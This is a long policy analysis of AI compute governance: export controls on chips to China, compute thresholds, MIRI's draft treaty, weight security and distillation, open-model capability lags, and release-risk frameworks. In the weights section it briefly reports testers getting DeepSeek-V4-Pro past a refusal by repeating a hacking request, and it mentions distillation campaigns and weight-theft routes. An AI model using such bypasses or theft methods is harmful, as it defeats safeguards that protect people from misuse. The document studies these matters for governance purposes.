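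Which effect matters more depends on the danger. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous when somebody else has a better one, so the access effect is the main concern there. Having the stronger model matters more in computer security, because defenders may use it to find and repair most flaws of a certain kind before an attacker can train a model that finds them. Since the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to test for dangers and share what they learn, which would give governments some time to prepare.

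Training spread over many sites could weaken rules that depend on large data centres. However, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that it does not reduce the total compute needed.

### How much compute it takes to invent a method

Researchers need compute to find better methods, as well as to use them. If finding them took a lot of compute, a limit on chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities would fall more slowly.

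*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware. All the models in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at the rate used above could do the same amount of computation in 28 hours.

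Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computation to develop. Some were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check whether the method made it worse. Development could still require many chips at once. The tests of ZeRO, which divides the contents of memory among the chips in a cluster, were short but used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, and about half with a limit of eight H100s. Some of the others might have been possible too, because researchers could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubted that American export controls do much to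 stop rival countries from inventing methods, since those countries probably already have enough chips to do so.

His totals leave out much of the compute actually used. Papers describe the experiments that worked and rarely the failed ones that came before. Other groups often did the large-scale testing later, and the catalogue includes nothing from closed laboratories or from reinforcement learning. It also counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two of them.

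The original transformer needed so little compute that almost any cap would have allowed it. But small experiments could not have shown how useful it would be at the size of GPT-3, and their results are sometimes misleading. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice partly to the small size of their models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Under a strict cap, researchers would probably still have plenty of ideas, but they would be much less sure which ones were worth using in a large run.

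Caps may also come to matter more. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the medians in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would exclude half of the new work, yet be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. But Barnett thinks a strict cap could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and work best in small training runs, the kind that a group with a few unmonitored chips could use.

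## What do controls on chips achieve when the method is public?

A cap on compute works only if governments can find the chips and decide who uses them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that governments can do this, although they cannot control equations the same way.

They start from the fact that large training runs are hard to hide. The kind of data centre that trained GPT-4 probably draws over 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Chips are also easy to withhold, because their owner can turn a customer away and a chip working for one customer cannot work for another at the same time. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published paper, even after the publisher has taken it down. Chips also come in countable units with known speeds, so regulators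 can set a numerical threshold and inspectors can check it.

Chip controls also work better because very few companies make the best chips. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that cannot buy them cannot quickly build its own.

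Sastry and colleagues also listed weaknesses of controls on chips. The controls miss small, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They become less effective as methods and hardware improve, and they give the countries they target a reason to build their own chips. They could also harm privacy and concentrate power, so Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to leave small amounts of compute unregulated.

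### American controls on China since 2022

The United States has in effect been testing this argument since October 2022. Chinese developers can read the same papers as American developers but cannot freely buy the best chips.

| Date | American decision | What it meant for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are fast both in arithmetic and in exchanging data with other chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold them the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links |
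| October 2023 | Licences for chips with fast arithmetic, whatever their links | The H800 was no longer available; Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed |
| April to August 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, then permission to sell it in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales stopped and became legal again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying |
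| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved customers, with 25% going to the US government | Access to a chip with nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Less access to Nvidia's newest chips, which they could not import |

The last change closed a gap in the rule of October 2023, which barred sales to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China but left unclear whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal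 since 2023. But BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate this. A data-centre owner would therefore have reasonable grounds to challenge the rule in court.

The new rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units (989 × 16), and the limit equals roughly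 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The control also applies to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage in about four months. They would need two years for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over fifty years for one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore allows enough chips to train useful models, but too few for anything close to the largest American runs.

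The H200 decision points the other way. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. At the round figure of $30,000 each used earlier, that is 80,000 chips. If they were all H200s and one company had them in one place, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. In practice several companies shared them, and some were probably the much slower H20. Still, a few quarters of legal sales on this scale could supply a frontier training run.

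Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested that week that he might let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips within two or three years, when better designs have overtaken them. Such a policy would aim only to delay China's access to each generation of chips.

### A wide gap in compute and a narrow one in capability

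The controls look effective when judged by estimated compute. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2026, a twenty-fifth of the largest published estimate for an American run. That American estimate was a year old, so the gap is probably wider.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would match their capabilities in around six months. A 25-fold gap in compute should cause a longer delay. If neither side's budget grows, the delay is 2.9 years when methods improve by 3× a year, 1.4 years at 10×, and nine months even at 60×.

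A good model can be trained with much less compute than the largest American run used. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI wanted to be cheap, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴.

Chinese developers have also had strong reasons to use chips efficiently. For example, DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training around the links between H800 chips, which were slow only because of the 2022 rule. But efficient methods cannot explain a lasting advantage, because DeepSeek published them and American companies with far more chips can use them too.

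Distillation has probably helped too, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind a leader but will struggle to overtake it.

Chinese companies also have more good chips than the rules seem to allow. They bought H800s legally for a year and H20s for longer, and they rented better chips abroad. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many would be enough for a very large training run if one company had them all, but smuggled chips go to many buyers.

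According to the Indian Express, a newer study of the published weights of leading Chinese models found numerical patterns typical of training on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company may import. The patterns are weak evidence of smuggling because they can indicate the type of chip but not where it was, and Chinese companies had apparently been free to rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

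Finally, the usual tests may make the gap look too small. Many of them consist of mathematics and programming problems, which suit reinforcement learning with automatic checking. That stage of training takes relatively little compute. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less compute. Knowledge of obscure facts seems to be harder to gain with little compute than skill at competition mathematics.

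These explanations probably all play a part, and no public data would let anyone work out how much each contributes. The lag is therefore a poor measure of the controls' effect, which depends on how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could buy as many chips as they liked. Given their engineers and money, they might not be behind at all.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that chip controls hold companies back comes from the companies they restrict. DeepSeek's chief executive said his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting customers buy more credit for its service for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress or win state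 support, but a company that turns away paying customers is probably telling the truth.

DeepSeek's trouble with its servers also suggests that chip controls limit how widely a developer can run its models. A developer trains a model once but needs chips for every answer the model gives and every experiment its researchers run. With too few chips, it can still produce one very good model, but it can serve fewer people and test fewer ideas. Rankings of the best models don't measure this. A shortage of chips would make it harder for a rival state to run millions of copies of a capable model at once, for instance to search for weaknesses in software, even if its best model were nearly as good as the leading ones.

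The main argument against the controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in November 2026, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Huawei already makes AI chips in quantity. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that it could produce at most 200,000 that year, which is too few to replace Nvidia but still a considerable number. If China builds a complete chip industry, the United States will have given up billions in sales and lost its influence over the chips. The shortage has also taught Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip, and they will keep that skill if chips become plentiful.

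Selling chips to China probably would not stop it from making its own, though. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had a policy to defend, and sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter are substantial. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 while it was on sale, so they seem to want a domestic industry whatever Washington allows. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If so, the controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. They may matter more in the long run than the controls on chips, because a factory can produce chips for decades, while a shipment of chips is useful for only a few years.

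The controls also strain relations with China, which can respond by restricting materials that the United States needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

The controls have failed to prevent Chinese companies from building capable models, which was to be expected once DeepSeek had legally bought its H800s. They have probably kept Chinese training runs smaller and AI services scarcer than they would otherwise have been. It is unknown whether this has also delayed any particular dangerous capability.

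### What a fixed number of FLOP misses

Export controls limit who gets chips, while a training-compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess the danger and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶, as do a Californian law and the export rules that China drafted in October 2026. Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before starting it, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

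As methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute. GPT-4's training used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. If the compute needed falls by 3× a year, a developer could have matched the model three years later with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, and avoided the extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute behind leading models has also doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many. Some experts therefore want the European threshold raised to 10²⁶. That makes sense if the law is meant only for frontier models, but a law against a particular dangerous capability would need a threshold that falls every year.

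A count of training FLOP also leaves out the compute that went into another model from which the new one was distilled, and the extra calculation that a reasoning model does each time it answers. It makes mixture-of-experts models look small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, for example, took about 3% of the compute that a model of the same size would need if it used all its weights for every token. China's draft has a second test, for models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models meet it, whereas ChinaTalk reports that no model released by a Chinese company is known to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But a developer could avoid the second test by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

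A more basic problem with enforcement is that, according to Ansari, the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to enforce thresholds by monitoring chips. They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft treaty is much more detailed and deals directly with the problem of public methods.

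The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times as much compute, though people could keep using existing models.

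Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, someone secretly training on 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training.

Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and informers, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors stationed with the chips would then check what they were doing. One simple measure is to connect the chips with slow cables. With present methods, training needs chips to exchange much more data than answering users does, so slow cables prevent training but still let the chips answer users. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them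 off. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and if they came close to superintelligence, the coalition might disrupt their work by other means.

Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research because better training methods would undo the controls on chips. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a hidden cluster that needs five years to train it today would need less than seven months in two years' time. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' normal progress, and a similar discovery might come without warning while the agreement was in force. If such progress continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider impractical and wrong.

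The draft therefore covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. The plan would leave published work, including the 2017 paper, public and is meant to prevent another advance like that paper.

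In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, also at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to do any of this. Some of the changes he lists are reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors. But the discovery of better methods is almost impossible to reverse, and widely scattered chips are difficult to gather. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he recommends steps that cost fairly little now: recording where chips are, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip production in a few countries, and encouraging small customers to rent compute instead of buying it.

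American export controls on lithography machines keep chip production concentrated, as Barnett wants. But every restriction on Nvidia's sales or on Chinese companies renting chips abroad gives China another reason to build chip factories that a future agreement would have to monitor, and it removes Chinese customers from data centres that others could inspect.

### Objections to the agreement

The obvious objection to a joint halt is political. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither side has said what they are. They also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions, which Bessent said would not affect the competition between their countries. These agreements are far from a joint halt. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and propose a staged version that starts with exchanging information. They believe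 that leaders would accept the whole agreement if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. They take that number from surveys and prominent researchers without defending it at length, but much depends on it, because a government that puts the chance at one in a million has little reason to stop.

Verification raises harder technical questions. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control chips and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Counters built into chips to record how much they compute could take up to four years to develop and four more to spread. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to evade detection. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues similarly judged that there were not even working prototypes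 of chips that check their own location.

Scher and colleagues reasonably reply that inspectors and cameras can do the job until the technology is ready, and that chips that are switched off need no sophisticated monitoring. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. Military data centres are harder because a state may refuse to open them even if it has nothing to hide. Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, to stop producing AI chips worldwide. Rivals could use satellite pictures and electricity use to check that a factory had closed. But this would do nothing about the chips already in use, whose number grows with each year of delay.

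The restrictions on research are the most objectionable part of the plan and the hardest to enforce. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and punish those who broke the rules. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest considering whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend these as necessary. They add that the default is worse for freedom, because a handful of people in one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

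Scher and colleagues also hope to keep the restrictions narrow. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of most of the relevant people. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and anyone could legally own sixteen. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Without training a dangerous model itself, such a group could find and publish a method that needs much less computing power.

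It is also hard to tell in advance which research to restrict. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, a specific use of the kind the draft allows, so an official who read their proposal in 2016 would probably have approved it.

Even a perfectly enforced cap would come too late if somebody had already trained a dangerous model. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. Barnett points out that no developer can yet prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy.

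## What do controls on trained weights achieve when the method is public?

If a laboratory publishes its method but keeps its weights private, every rival has to repeat the training unless the weights leak. How much it helps to guard the weights depends on how much cheaper the model is to run than to train, and on how soon others can get an equivalent model some other way.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

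Training takes three times as much calculation per token as running the finished model. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took as much calculation as writing 44 trillion tokens of answers. Anyone who has the weights can skip that training. They need enough chips to hold 671 gigabytes, which means at least nine H100s, or $18 an hour at the rent assumed earlier. DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million at the same rent per chip.

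The difference is larger at the frontier, where training may take as many as 100,000 chips. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in a little over two hours, and thirteen H100s can hold it. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep sixteen H100s unmonitored, so it would not stop people from running a model someone else had trained.

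Open models vary widely in the hardware they need. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. For people without such a machine, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policies. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, by contrast, fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year.

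### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and shut the model down. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, and people with the weights can often train them out. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got it to comply without retraining the model, by repeating the request a few times.

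Sharing weights with a selected group is not much safer than publishing them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Barnett thinks authorities might stop the spread if only a small group had the weights, but they could hardly verify that nobody in the group had made another copy. Even a laboratory that doesn't share its weights has many copies of them, because training puts the weights on many chips at once and engineers save versions along the way.

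The same permanence is useful to honest users. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its patients' data there, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. By contrast, customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access in June 2026, when an American export order led the company to switch both models off (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

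### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold weights as a safety measure. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

By then outsiders had already built their own versions. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI announced its model. They followed OpenAI's paper, gathered similar text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which they got free as research credits. A few weeks before their release, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had decided not to publish a version he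 had trained, after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the delay did any good. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm.

GPT-3 stayed exclusive for longer. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and sold hosted access from June. Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size, in May 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper. That July, BigScience, an international group of researchers, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. Both models generally did worse than GPT-3 in tests, so a true equivalent came a little later.

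GPT-3's method was no more secret than GPT-2's, but a training run now cost millions of dollars, and few groups had the chips or the experience. DeepMind had both, and by the end of 2020 it had trained a larger model than GPT-3, called Gopher, but did not release it. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights therefore delayed access to a comparable model by about seven months for its strongest rival and about two years for the general public.

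### How far open models trail now

The public now waits much less than two years for open-weight models to match closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by taking a new open-weight model and checking when closed models first reached the same score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January.

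The four-month estimate may be too short. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. The estimate also depends on which model one picks from Epoch AI's table. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai released the same month as Kimi K2.6, scored 149.9, about the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier. Each of these scores has a margin of error several points wide.

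Other estimates of the gap are longer. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, since developers can train for them. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

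For containment, hacking ability is more informative than a general average. AISI gave two open models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with five attempts at each. It also tested them in simulated company networks. The main network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the main network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the network.

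AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro respectively.

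Two more estimates of the lag in hacking ability are close to AISI's. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, found a lag of 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Most recently, Epoch AI reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its index of hacking tests, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

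| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
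| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table shows no steady trend. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026 and Epoch AI's rose slightly, but each figure is based on comparing only a few models. About half a year is a reasonable working estimate.

It may not hold for the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its July result does not predict how soon open models will make the same jumps. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch AI counts back from that release, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before the April jumps.

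A single figure for the lag also hides large differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Kimi K3, for example, beat the best American models at building the visible part of websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated it as the end of a lead that officials had put at six to twelve months. But when the British and American institutes then tested it together on hacking, it did significantly worse than the latest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

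A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the repaired code before sending it to users, so anyone could read it and work out what had been wrong. The model could exploit these flaws without discovering new ones, as long as it produced an attack before users received the update.

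### Distillation and theft

The easiest way to get around withheld weights is to wait for a rival to release the weights of a similarly good model. A developer who doesn't want to wait can distil the closed model instead.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Google had also reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

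Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would yield 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3 and far too little to train a model from scratch. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from R1, a twentieth as many as the exchanges Anthropic counted, to teach six smaller models to reason. Distillation therefore helps most in the last stages of training, for someone who already has a good model or can download one.

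The evidence comes from Anthropic itself and concerns its competitors. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, since laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic specifically complains that the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

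Distillation may copy some abilities better than others, which The Decoder suggested as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. For example, if a closed model refuses to write attacks, people who collect its answers would get plenty of good website code but very few attacks. Safeguards on a hosted model would then also limit what others can distil from it. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether this happened with Kimi K3.

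Anyone who stole the weights would have the complete trained model at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attempt such a theft, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
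|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' agencies in routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

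A frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in chip rental alone, so a successful theft at level 4 would cost much less than training the model. RAND judged that no laboratory could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would take years and government help.

The laboratories claim much less than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard, roughly level 3, meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but expressly not sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but recommending a level does not mean the company claims to have reached it. Outsiders can check very little of this.

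One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which relies on the file being large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove a terabyte, and somebody might notice. This kind of limit cannot protect an unpublished training method, because the method fits in a short document. Compression makes the limit less effective for weights too, because a thief may accept a slightly worse model in a much smaller file.

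### Dangerous compared with what?

Developers who publish weights often defend the practice by saying that people could do the same harm without them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based a test on this defense in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software.

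The first step in applying the test is to name a particular threat, such as a criminal who sends fraudulent emails. The next is to find out how much of this already happens and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, deal with it. The last is to assess what the open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt, and to state what remains uncertain. The model may add little to email fraud, because the hard part is getting past the filter and persuading the victim to act, and a filter can block an email whether a person or a model wrote it.

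Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of these steps. There was good evidence that open image generators had made fake sexual images easier to produce. The evidence on biological weapons was poor, because few studies had compared a model's help with what people could find on the internet. That finding is from early 2024 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which can do much that a search engine cannot.

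The marginal risk test can miss the total increase in risk when releases are frequent. Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 20% more likely than the one before (an invented figure). Every developer can call its own marginal risk small, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as likely. A regulator can avoid this by measuring from a fixed date, but then the most recent developer is blamed for risk that earlier releases added.

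Hosted models are also an awkward baseline for judging open ones. An open model may be no more capable than a closed one that anybody can rent, but the closed one is monitored and its owner can ban customers. Kapoor and colleagues count weak monitoring among the features that distinguish open models.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey builds his model around differences in marginal risk between groups. He quantifies two of the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe listed: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and how well defenders can use it.

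Suppose a laboratory keeps its weights private. Every other group then looks for a substitute, by theft, distillation, its own training or a rival's release. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the laboratory had published the weights, everyone would have had the capability from the start. Release therefore adds, on average,

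added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, and 0.70 for defenders, such as the many small teams that maintain free software. The table sets q to 1 for everybody and t to one year.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Added by release |
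|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
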